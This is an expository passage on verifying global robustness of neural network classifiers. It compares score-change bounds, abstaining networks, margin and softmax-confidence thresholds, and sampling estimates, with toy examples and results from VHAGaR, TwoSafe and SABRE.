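A certified ball, pattern or path covers only the inputs inside it. The alternative is to prove a property that holds for every input in the domain, so that the guarantee also covers new inputs. That property can't be local robustness at every input, because no useful classifier has it.

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Suppose a classifier gives label A to one image and label B to another. Changing every pixel value in a straight line from the first image to the second produces a path of images, all of them valid inputs because their pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The label is A at the start and B at the end, so the initial run of As must end at some point on the path. Any ball around that point, however small, contains an image with label A and an image with another label, so the classifier is not locally robust there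 at any positive radius.

On any connected domain, meaning one that can't be divided into separate pieces, a classifier can have a positive radius at every input only if it gives every input the same label. A positive radius means that all sufficiently close inputs share the input's label. If a classifier with more than one label had a positive radius at every input, even a different one for each, the inputs labelled A and all the others would form two separate pieces, so the domain would not be connected.

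Stored images have 256 levels per value, so they don't form a connected domain. An L-infinity radius below 1/255 holds trivially, because the ball contains no other stored image. But a radius of 1/255 can't hold at every image if the classifier assigns more than one label. An image labelled A can be turned into one labelled B by changing one value by one level at a time, and the label has to change at at least one of those steps.

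Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, accept that inputs near the decision boundary will change label, and exempt them from the robustness requirement. Other researchers deal with the boundary differently, so "global robustness" refers to several properties, which imply different things about an unchecked input.

### Limiting how far the scores move

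One approach drops the label from the requirement and limits the scores instead. For the score F_i of class i, a radius ε and a limit δ, it requires that

for all x, x′ in the domain with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, |F_i(x) − F_i(x′)| ≤ δ.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition with L-infinity distance. Its example is a network that controls a car's speed in adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should lead to similar commands. The output is a number, so the designer wants a limit on how much it can change.

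If the score has Lipschitz constant K, it has this property for every ε, with δ = Kε. The property is weaker than a Lipschitz bound because it is stated for only one ε and allows the score to change by the full δ over a distance much shorter than ε.

A classifier can have the property and still give nearby inputs different labels. The toy classifier gives class A the score 3u + 4v − 5, which changes by at most 0.7 when u and v each change by at most 0.1, so the property holds everywhere with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.7. But the score is 0.15 at (0.65, 0.8) and −0.15 at (0.55, 0.8), so the label changes between two inputs that are 0.1 apart. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen raise this objection to Reluplex and to later methods that analyse two copies of a network. These methods find the largest possible change in the outputs, which doesn't show whether the classification changes.

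Suppose that no class score changes by more than δ within distance ε of any input. An unchecked input then keeps its label throughout the ball of radius ε if its top score exceeds the next highest by more than 2δ, because the top score can fall by at most δ and another score can rise by at most δ. With a smaller margin, the property guarantees only that the scores stay close.

### Letting the network abstain

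Leino and colleagues keep the labels but allow the network to refuse an input. Their definition writes ⊥ for a refusal:

for all x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, F(x) = F(x′) or F(x) = ⊥ or F(x′) = ⊥.

Two inputs within ε of each other can therefore never receive different labels, although the network may refuse one or both.

To build such a network, they add one extra score to an ordinary one. Let j be the predicted class, and let K_i limit how fast the score of class i changes per unit of distance. The extra score is

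F_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of ( F_i(x) + (K_i + K_j) · ε ).

The network outputs a label only if the predicted class scores higher than the extra score. Within a distance of ε, the predicted class's score can fall by at most K_j · ε and rival i's score can rise by at most K_i · ε. The extra score covers the worst case for the strongest rival, so if the predicted class exceeds it, no rival can catch up within that distance. This proves Leino and colleagues' first theorem: whenever the network outputs a label, it is the original classifier's label, and the original classifier is locally robust at that input with radius ε.

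In the toy classifier, K is 5 for class A and 0 for class B. With ε = 0.5, the extra score at (3, 4) is 0 + 5 · 0.5 = 2.5. Class A scores 20, which is higher, so the network outputs A. At (0.8, 0.9) class A scores 1, which is below the extra score of 2.5, so the network rejects the input. That input is 0.2 from the boundary, so a certified radius of 0.5 would have been false. The rejected inputs form a strip that extends 0.5 to each side of the boundary.

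The strip is twice as wide as the radius that the network checks, so checking a radius of ε/2 is enough to keep differently labelled inputs at least ε apart. This is Leino and colleagues' second theorem, and it follows from the midpoint argument used earlier for certified balls. If two differently labelled inputs were at most ε apart, their midpoint would need both labels.

For an unchecked input y, one run of the network gives either a label with a certified radius or a refusal. The theorem also implies something about y before that run. Suppose the network checks radius ε and has answered x. A certificate at x alone implies nothing about an input 1.5ε away. But if the network answers that input, it must give it the same label as x, because two answered inputs with different labels are always more than 2ε apart. (It may still refuse y, even when y is very close to x.)

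A network that refuses every input satisfies the definition, so training has to discourage refusals. Leino and colleagues treat refusal as an additional class that is never the correct answer. An ordinary training objective then penalises the network on every training image unless the label it predicts is both correct and certified.

For such a network, certified accuracy is the share of test images that it answers correctly. The network scored 58.4% on CIFAR-10, about 7 percentage points higher than the better of two older methods that don't rely on random sampling. On MNIST at radius 1.58, it beat the better of the two by about 15 points. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 1.5 hours, compared with 2.6 and 8.6 hours for the older methods, based on the reported times per pass over the data. The slowest method ran on a different graphics card.

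Some of the refusals are probably unnecessary. For 69.2% of the test images, the CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label and an attack failed to change it. The share that is correct and truly robust therefore lies between 58.4% and 69.2%, so the network may refuse up to 11 images in 100 that it could have answered safely.

### Requiring robustness only above a threshold

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen exempt every input that the network classifies with a small margin. For a threshold T and radius ε, they require that

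for all x, x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, if M(x) ≥ T then f(x′) = f(x).

M(x) is the margin, which the paper calls the class confidence. If T is high enough, any network meets the requirement, because no input qualifies. The informative value is the smallest T for which the requirement holds, and the paper's program, VHAGaR, searches for it.

The smallest threshold is just above the largest margin of any fragile input, meaning an input whose label can change within ε. VHAGaR therefore looks for an input x and an altered version x′ such that x′ has a different label and the margin at x is as large as possible.

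They define the threshold separately for each class, and optionally for each wrong label. In one MNIST network, they studied an alteration that blackens a 5 by 5 pixel square near the centre. An image labelled 5 needs a margin above 2 to guarantee that this alteration can't turn it into a 4, and above 13 to guarantee that it can't turn it into a 0. A margin of 6 therefore rules out a change to 4 but doesn't rule out a change to 0.

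### The threshold as a reusable certificate

Once somebody has proved a threshold T for radius ε, certifying a new input y takes one run of the network. If the margin M(y) is at least T, then y has a certified radius of ε. Unlike an inherited radius, this radius doesn't require y to be near any tested input. A designer can compute thresholds for several radii in advance and give each new input the largest radius whose threshold its margin reaches.

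A Lipschitz constant provides such a threshold for every radius. Suppose the difference between any two scores changes at a rate of at most K. Then every input x with margin M(x) has the Lipschitz radius M(x)/K, so an input that is fragile at radius ε has a margin of at most K · ε. The smallest threshold at radius ε is therefore at most K · ε.

The smallest threshold can be far below that bound. Suppose the gap between two classes grows by 1 per unit of distance from the boundary until the gap reaches 5, and by 100 per unit after that. Then K is 100, and for ε = 0.1 the Lipschitz bound is 10. But the fragile inputs all lie within 0.1 of the boundary, where the gap is at most 0.1, so any margin above 0.1 is enough. For an input with a margin of 2, the threshold certifies a radius of 0.1, while the Lipschitz constant certifies only 0.02.

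However, one steep place can make the threshold useless for a whole class. In the earlier one-neuron network, the margin is 1 for every t up to 1.04 and then drops to zero at 1.05. For any ε of 0.01 or more, the input 1.04 is fragile and has a margin of 1. No input labelled A has a larger margin, so none gets a certificate, including t = −3, whose exact radius is 4.05. A complete verifier examines each ball separately, so it can distinguish inputs that have the same margin but different distances from the boundary, which a threshold can't do.

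### Thresholds on softmax confidence

Many classifiers report a confidence between 0 and 1 instead of a margin. The softmax function computes it by raising e to the power of each class's score and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) use a definition based on this confidence in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. If the confidence at x is above τ, every input within ε of x must have the same label as x. They call this the asymmetric property because the neighbour's confidence doesn't matter.

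They also propose a weaker, symmetric property:

for all x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, if the confidence exceeds τ at both x and x′, then f(x) = f(x′).

The symmetric property can hold when the asymmetric one fails. Suppose the input is a single number t, and the scores are t for class A and 0 for class B. The label changes at t = 0, and the confidence exceeds 0.75 when t is more than about 1.10 from zero. With ε = 1.5, the asymmetric property fails because t = 1.1 has label A with high confidence while t = −0.4 has label B. The symmetric property holds because the confidence at −0.4 is only about 0.6, and confident inputs with different labels are at least about 2.20 apart.

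Athavale and colleagues argue that the weaker, symmetric property is enough when a system rejects low-confidence outputs or sends them to a person. This property is Leino and colleagues' definition applied to a network that refuses every input with confidence τ or below. But it guarantees less about each answered input than Leino and colleagues' own network, which gives a certified radius with every answer. Under the symmetric property, a tiny change to an answered input can still flip the underlying label if the confidence also falls to τ or below, so that the system refuses the altered input.

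The midpoint argument again shows that the asymmetric property at radius ε implies the symmetric one at radius 2ε, provided the midpoint is also a permitted input. This matches the example, where the asymmetric property holds for ε up to about 1.10 and the symmetric one up to about 2.20.

A confidence above τ implies a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is 0.41 for τ = 0.6 and 4.60 for τ = 0.99. How strict a threshold of 0.99 is therefore depends on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves every label and every exact radius unchanged but raises the confidence almost everywhere, so more of the fragile inputs pass the threshold.

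### Why comparing two runs costs more

A local verifier runs the network once to find the label at x, then analyses a single unknown input x′. For a global verifier, both x and x′ are unknown, so it has to describe the network's calculation twice, once for each input, and link the two descriptions by the condition that the inputs are close.

VHAGaR extends MIPVerify, which gives every undecided ReLU unit an on/off variable. Two copies of the network need two variables per unit, which doubles the exponent in the worst-case running time. With 20 undecided units, the number of combinations rises from about a million to about a trillion. More units are also undecided, because x can be anywhere in the domain instead of inside a small ball.

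Faster methods calculate bounds instead of trying combinations, but if they bound the two runs separately, they ignore the fact that the inputs are close. Athavale and colleagues illustrate this with two copies of a tiny network that receive the same input. The outputs are always equal, but subtracting the separate bounds for one unit allows a difference anywhere between −1 and 1.

VHAGaR reduces the work by finding units that must behave alike in both copies. If the alteration only blackens one pixel, every unit that doesn't depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies and needs one switch instead of two. Before the main search, the program also runs an attack that starts from up to 10,000 inputs with a wide range of margins, and changes both the inputs and their alterations to find fragile inputs with larger margins. The largest margin among these fragile inputs is a lower limit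 on the threshold, and the on/off states that most of them share give the solver a starting point.

The solver can stop at any time and return a range that contains the smallest threshold. To get a valid certificate, a user has to use the upper end of this range.

### What VHAGaR found

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks of 20 to 2,077 neurons and allowed three hours for each pair of an original and a wrong label. The average gap between the upper and lower limits was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, which they extended with a bisection over thresholds. VHAGaR was also about 130 times as fast. The gaps appear to be in units of the networks' raw scores, whose largest possible margins ranged from about 3 to 147.

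For every network and alteration in the published tables, Marabou's average upper limit was above the largest margin any input can have. A threshold that high is valid but certifies no input, so the comparison mostly shows that a general-purpose verifier couldn't solve this problem in three hours.

VHAGaR's own thresholds are much tighter, but often too high for real images. The table gives results for L-infinity distance as percentages of the largest margin any input can have, averaged over pairs of labels. The last column gives the highest margin of any image in the dataset on the same scale.

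| Network | Neurons | Radius | Smallest threshold lies between | Minutes | Highest margin in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained against attacks | 100 | 0.05 | 57 and 58 | 3.9 | 73 |
| MNIST, trained against attacks | 100 | 0.1 | 80 and 81 | 0.4 | 73 |
| MNIST, smaller convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23 and 44 | 180 | 30 |
| MNIST, smaller convolutional | 550 | 0.1 | 49 and 59 | 166 | 30 |
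| MNIST, larger convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25 and 25 | 4.9 | 42 |
| MNIST, larger convolutional | 2,077 | 0.1 | 49 and 50 | 2.4 | 42 |

At radius 0.1, even the lower limit is above the highest margin in the dataset for all three networks, so for a typical pair of digits, no MNIST image would get a certificate, even with a better verifier. At 0.05, some images can get certificates on the first and third networks, but only those with unusually large margins. Requiring safety against all nine wrong labels at once raises the thresholds further.

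The threshold varied widely for other alterations. On the larger convolutional network, blackening a 5-by-5 square in the corner needed a threshold of 2%, rotating the image by one degree needed about 60%, and shifting it by one to three pixels in each direction needed 99%. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call the high thresholds for small shifts and rotations counterintuitive, since a person would hardly notice these changes.

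### Tracking the difference between the runs

Two methods from 2026 follow the difference between the two runs through the network, together with the runs themselves.

Athavale and colleagues' program TwoSafe uses zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a fixed list of directions, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. Linear layers turn one zonotope into another exactly, so only ReLU units whose input could be either positive or negative require an approximation. TwoSafe keeps one zonotope for each of the two runs and a third for the difference between them.

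The main problem was describing all pairs of inputs within ε of each other. TwoSafe represents each input as a part shared by both plus a separate offset of up to ε/2 in either direction. For a value between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, the shared part ranges from 0.05 to 0.95, and each input can differ from it by up to 0.05. The pair 0 and 0.1, for example, has the shared part 0.05. Athavale and colleagues prove that this covers every permitted pair and no others.

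If the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the problem in two by splitting the shared part or one of the separate movements. The two subproblems overlap, so no pair is lost. Cutting the input range at 0.5 and requiring both inputs to be on the same side would miss pairs such as 0.48 and 0.52.

The table gives the lowest confidence level, of the five tested (0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99), that TwoSafe proved for three networks with a limit of two hours. The networks identify particles at CERN, advise aircraft on avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu) and recognise human activities from wearable sensors.

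| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | Lowest τ proved, asymmetric | Lowest τ proved, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 seconds) | 0.8 (58 seconds) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 seconds) | 0.6 (6,914 seconds) |
| Activities | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 seconds) | 0.6 (11 seconds) |
| Activities | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 seconds) | 0.9 (11 seconds) |

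The earlier verifier for the asymmetric property had handled at most 15 ReLU units. On these three networks, it either ran out of time or memory or returned counterexamples that Athavale and colleagues found to be false. Their results table doesn't include VHAGaR, which had already handled 2,077 neurons with a threshold on the margin.

The guarantees cover very small changes. The activity network's inputs range from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.001 is 0.05% of the range. For ACAS Xu, the proof covers only part of the domain, with three of the five inputs confined to intervals between 0.05 and 0.08 wide. The activity network was also easier to verify than expected for its size, because it was trained with a penalty known to help verifiers.

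Fukuda and colleagues' program, SABRE, verifies the limit on score changes. It uses branch and bound, splitting on which of the two runs sends the larger number into a ReLU unit rather than on whether the unit is on or off. If the first run's input to the unit is larger, its output is at least as large as the second run's, and the gap between the outputs is no wider than the gap between the inputs. Knowing the sign of the difference therefore removes many impossible cases. In their small example, an ordinary split bounds the final difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while the new split narrows it to between −0.067 and 0.15.

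Even after every such split, the difference at a unit can be anything from zero to its previous size, so the method is sound but incomplete. Fukuda and colleagues report that SABRE solved more of 817 problems, in less time, than methods that split on single units. The problems included networks for ACAS Xu, handwritten digits and traffic signs.

### Accepting a small probability of failure

If a network is too large for these verifiers and a small share of exceptions is acceptable, a designer can estimate a threshold from random inputs. The designer draws n inputs independently, runs a sound local certifier on each at radius ε, and sets the threshold at the largest margin among the inputs that the certifier failed to certify.

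This threshold is reliable for most inputs from the same source. Let p be the share of exceptions that the designer will tolerate, where an exception is an input with a margin above the threshold that the certifier couldn't certify. Rank all uncertifiable inputs in the population by margin, and consider the highest-ranked ones that together make up a share p. Exceptions can exceed p only if all n draws miss this group, which has a probability of at most

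(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ exp(−pn).

With n = 6,908 and p = 0.001, this probability is 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 3.5 million draws for the same precision, because it allows for any number of failures in the sample. The number of draws doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

The share p is a fraction of all inputs, not just those that pass the threshold. If only 2% of inputs have a margin above the threshold, a share of 0.001 could be as much as 5% of those inputs. As with certified accuracy, the new inputs must be random draws from the sampled population. An attack can't replace the certifier, because it may miss a counterexample and make the threshold too low. An overly conservative certifier only makes the threshold higher than necessary.

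Published sampling tools have used fewer samples and different rules. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that Groma was tested with 100 samples and DeepTRE with at most 5,300. By the rule above, 100 samples would support a tolerated share of only about 3% with 95% confidence.

Two sampling methods, each using 70,000 inputs, gave estimates that were on average about 9 and 26 times lower than VHAGaR's lower limit. The first method took the largest margin of any fragile image in the dataset. The second drew random noise and averaged the fragile margins, as Groma does. The second result isn't surprising, because an average is a poor guide to a worst case. The first result means that the inputs that determine the threshold look unlike anything in the dataset.

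### Do meaningless inputs matter?

A property that covers every input also covers noise, so a network could fail it because its prediction is not robust near some image of static that no camera will ever produce.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen reply that restricting the property to meaningful inputs would require a formal description of which inputs are meaningful, which generally doesn't exist. Covering all inputs is then the safe choice, because whatever holds for all of them also holds for the meaningful ones.

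That answers the worry about validity, but the threshold can be too high to certify many robust images. In their smallest MNIST network, with 20 neurons, the smallest threshold for brightening an image by up to 0.25 was 28% of the largest possible margin. In the dataset, no fragile image had a margin above 8%, and no image had a margin above 29% (all averaged over pairs of labels). So a typical image with a margin of 20% is robust to brightening, but the threshold doesn't certify it because some image unlike those in the dataset is fragile with the same margin or a larger one.

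Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that their thresholds fall within the range of real images' margins, averaging 0.9 times the highest margin in the dataset. Few images have margins above a threshold that close to the maximum. Without rotations and shifts, the average falls to 0.69.

The objection is weaker for networks with a few physical inputs. Most combinations of distance, heading and speed in ACAS Xu describe a situation two aircraft could be in, so there is little noise to exclude. The objection is also weaker for a network that abstains, because the user loses nothing when it refuses static. Leino and colleagues want the refused inputs to be the meaningless ones. But their Lipschitz constant has to hold over the whole input space, so a steep region among meaningless images can make the network refuse real ones.

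Sampling from real photographs avoids the problem because noise rarely appears in the sample. However, the resulting threshold gives no protection against someone who deliberately submits an image unlike any photograph, which may be the most important case for a system that accepts files from strangers.
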